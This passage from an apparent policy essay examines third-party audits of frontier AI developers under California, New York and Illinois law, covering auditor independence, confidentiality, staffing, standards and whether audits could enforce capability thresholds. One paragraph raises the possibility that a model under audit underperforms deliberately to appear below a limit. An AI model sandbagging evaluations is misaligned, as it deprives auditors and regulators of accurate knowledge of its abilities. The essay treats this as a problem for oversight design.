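The Federation models its proposal partly on FedRAMP, the programme through which federal agencies approve cloud services. FedRAMP publishes a list of approved services but restricts access to the detailed security files. A similar list of models that had completed the federal review would let a hospital check a developer's claim that M was among them, and would reveal nothing about the NSA's tasks.

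### Audit clauses in state law

In July 2025 a California Assembly committee proposed amending SB 53 to require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they followed their own safety protocols. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, explains that the 2030 start date was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed the audit requirement before passing the law.

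The July draft would also have required a developer to publish how much access it gave outside evaluators before release, whether those evaluators were independent, and any limits it placed on what they could tell the public or the government. It would have restricted contracts that stopped outside assessors from taking certain information to the attorney general. SB 53 as enacted requires developers to disclose only the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and its whistleblower protections cover employees. Losing these clauses may have done as much harm as losing the audit, because the clauses would have applied immediately.

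New York's law does not require an audit, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists an audit requirement and *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the state initially passed something similar. These descriptions probably come from an earlier draft.

Bills in Illinois and Michigan in 2025 would have required a "reputable third-party auditor" to check every year whether each developer was following its own protocol. In July 2026, Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to pass a law of this kind. Michigan had not enacted its bill by then.

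The Illinois law, SB 315, does require audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that the audit duty has "no analog in California or New York law". The duty applies from 1 January 2028, two years earlier than California's proposed audit requirement would have. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor must also report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain each failure and recommend improvements.

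The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. From this description, officials appear to receive the redacted copy too, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the full evidence. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation.

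Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by developers would have the interest or expertise to challenge trade-secret claims. METR's reviews suggest that expertise is not the main obstacle, since a technical evaluator can judge whether a passage would help a rival. But METR made such judgments because Anthropic specifically asked it to. Illinois officials could give auditors METR's four criteria and ask them to do the same.

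### Payment, secrecy, staff and standards

The most familiar objection to audits is that the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Enron's and Wirecard's auditors failed to stop huge frauds, and Brundage and colleagues blame such failures partly on auditors' dependence on a few large clients. Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI auditor would struggle to stay below those limits because there are so few frontier developers.

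Making the fee independent of the result helps a little, but the auditor will still want to be hired next year. It would be better for someone other than the developer to choose and pay the auditor. Illinois already lets its emergency management agency charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running its law. Legislators could add auditors' pay to those fees and let the agency assign an auditor to each company.

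Nondisclosure agreements are easier to defend, because developers would not show M's transcripts to an auditor who could publish them. An agreement becomes a problem when it also covers the auditor's conclusion. AEF-1, a standard from a group of AI evaluators, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. OpenAI has published excerpts from its testing agreements. California's abandoned disclosure clause would have required such openness.

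Confidentiality agreements also don't stop courts from ordering companies to hand over reports. A federal court ordered Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach at the bank. A developer could fear that a frank audit of M would become evidence in a lawsuit, and might press for vague wording. A law could bar the use of audit reports in private lawsuits, but this would also deprive people harmed by M of evidence.

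The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve quickly. One employee carried out METR's first embedded assessment. Many experts own shares in AI companies, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, while recent employees of AI companies could work on narrow technical questions under supervision. That seems a sensible compromise for a few years. Waiting for the auditing industry to grow may not work, because firms have little reason to train auditors until a law creates demand for them.

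The most serious objection is the lack of a standard. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but these explain how to conduct an audit, and there is no agreement on how capable a model may be or how strong its safeguards should be. Brundage and colleagues say that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist for frontier AI. In 2028, auditors will therefore mostly have to check each company against its own framework.

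### Whether an audit could enforce a capability threshold

An Illinois auditor has to judge whether M's developer kept to its own threshold, but doesn't have to judge whether that threshold was reckless. The audit would still catch a developer that ignored its threshold.

An auditor could check a limit set by law in much the same way, by running protected tasks on M and publishing only whether M was above or below the limit. An attacker would learn very little from this result. The developer could see the reasons for it in confidence and ask for a second auditor or a closed court hearing.

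A finding that M is above the limit would be much easier to trust than one that it is below. If M solves 83 tasks under fair conditions, it can solve at least those 83. If it solves only 78, M may be below the limit, but it may also have underperformed deliberately or the auditor may have had too little time. A public limit therefore needs rules on how hard auditors must try, including how many attempts they make, which tools they use and whether they can train M further. Without such rules, developers will look for the auditors least able to draw out a model's abilities.

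A company that needs a favorable result to release its model also has a reason to restrict the auditor's access. In financial auditing, a company that withholds records can expect the auditor to qualify its opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar adverse conclusions when a developer refuses access without a good reason. A legislature could go further and treat M as above the limit until its developer provides access.

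Charnock and colleagues associate release decisions with AL3, the level at which evaluators see everything and security risks are greatest. A threshold that only triggered extra safeguards or a government review could rely on less access, because wrongly triggering it or failing to trigger it would do less damage. If regulators wanted assurance that a company had no hidden training runs, compute thresholds would need something like an AAL-3 audit. METR's experience with Anthropic's estimates shows that current reviews fall far short of that.

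A legislature or agency, not the auditors, has to set the threshold and decide whether 80 tasks is too many, and a regulator has to be able to stop the release. Illinois could start by having its auditors run a common set of private tasks and send the scores to the attorney general along with their opinions on compliance. After a few years, officials would have comparable scores measured by auditors instead of the companies.
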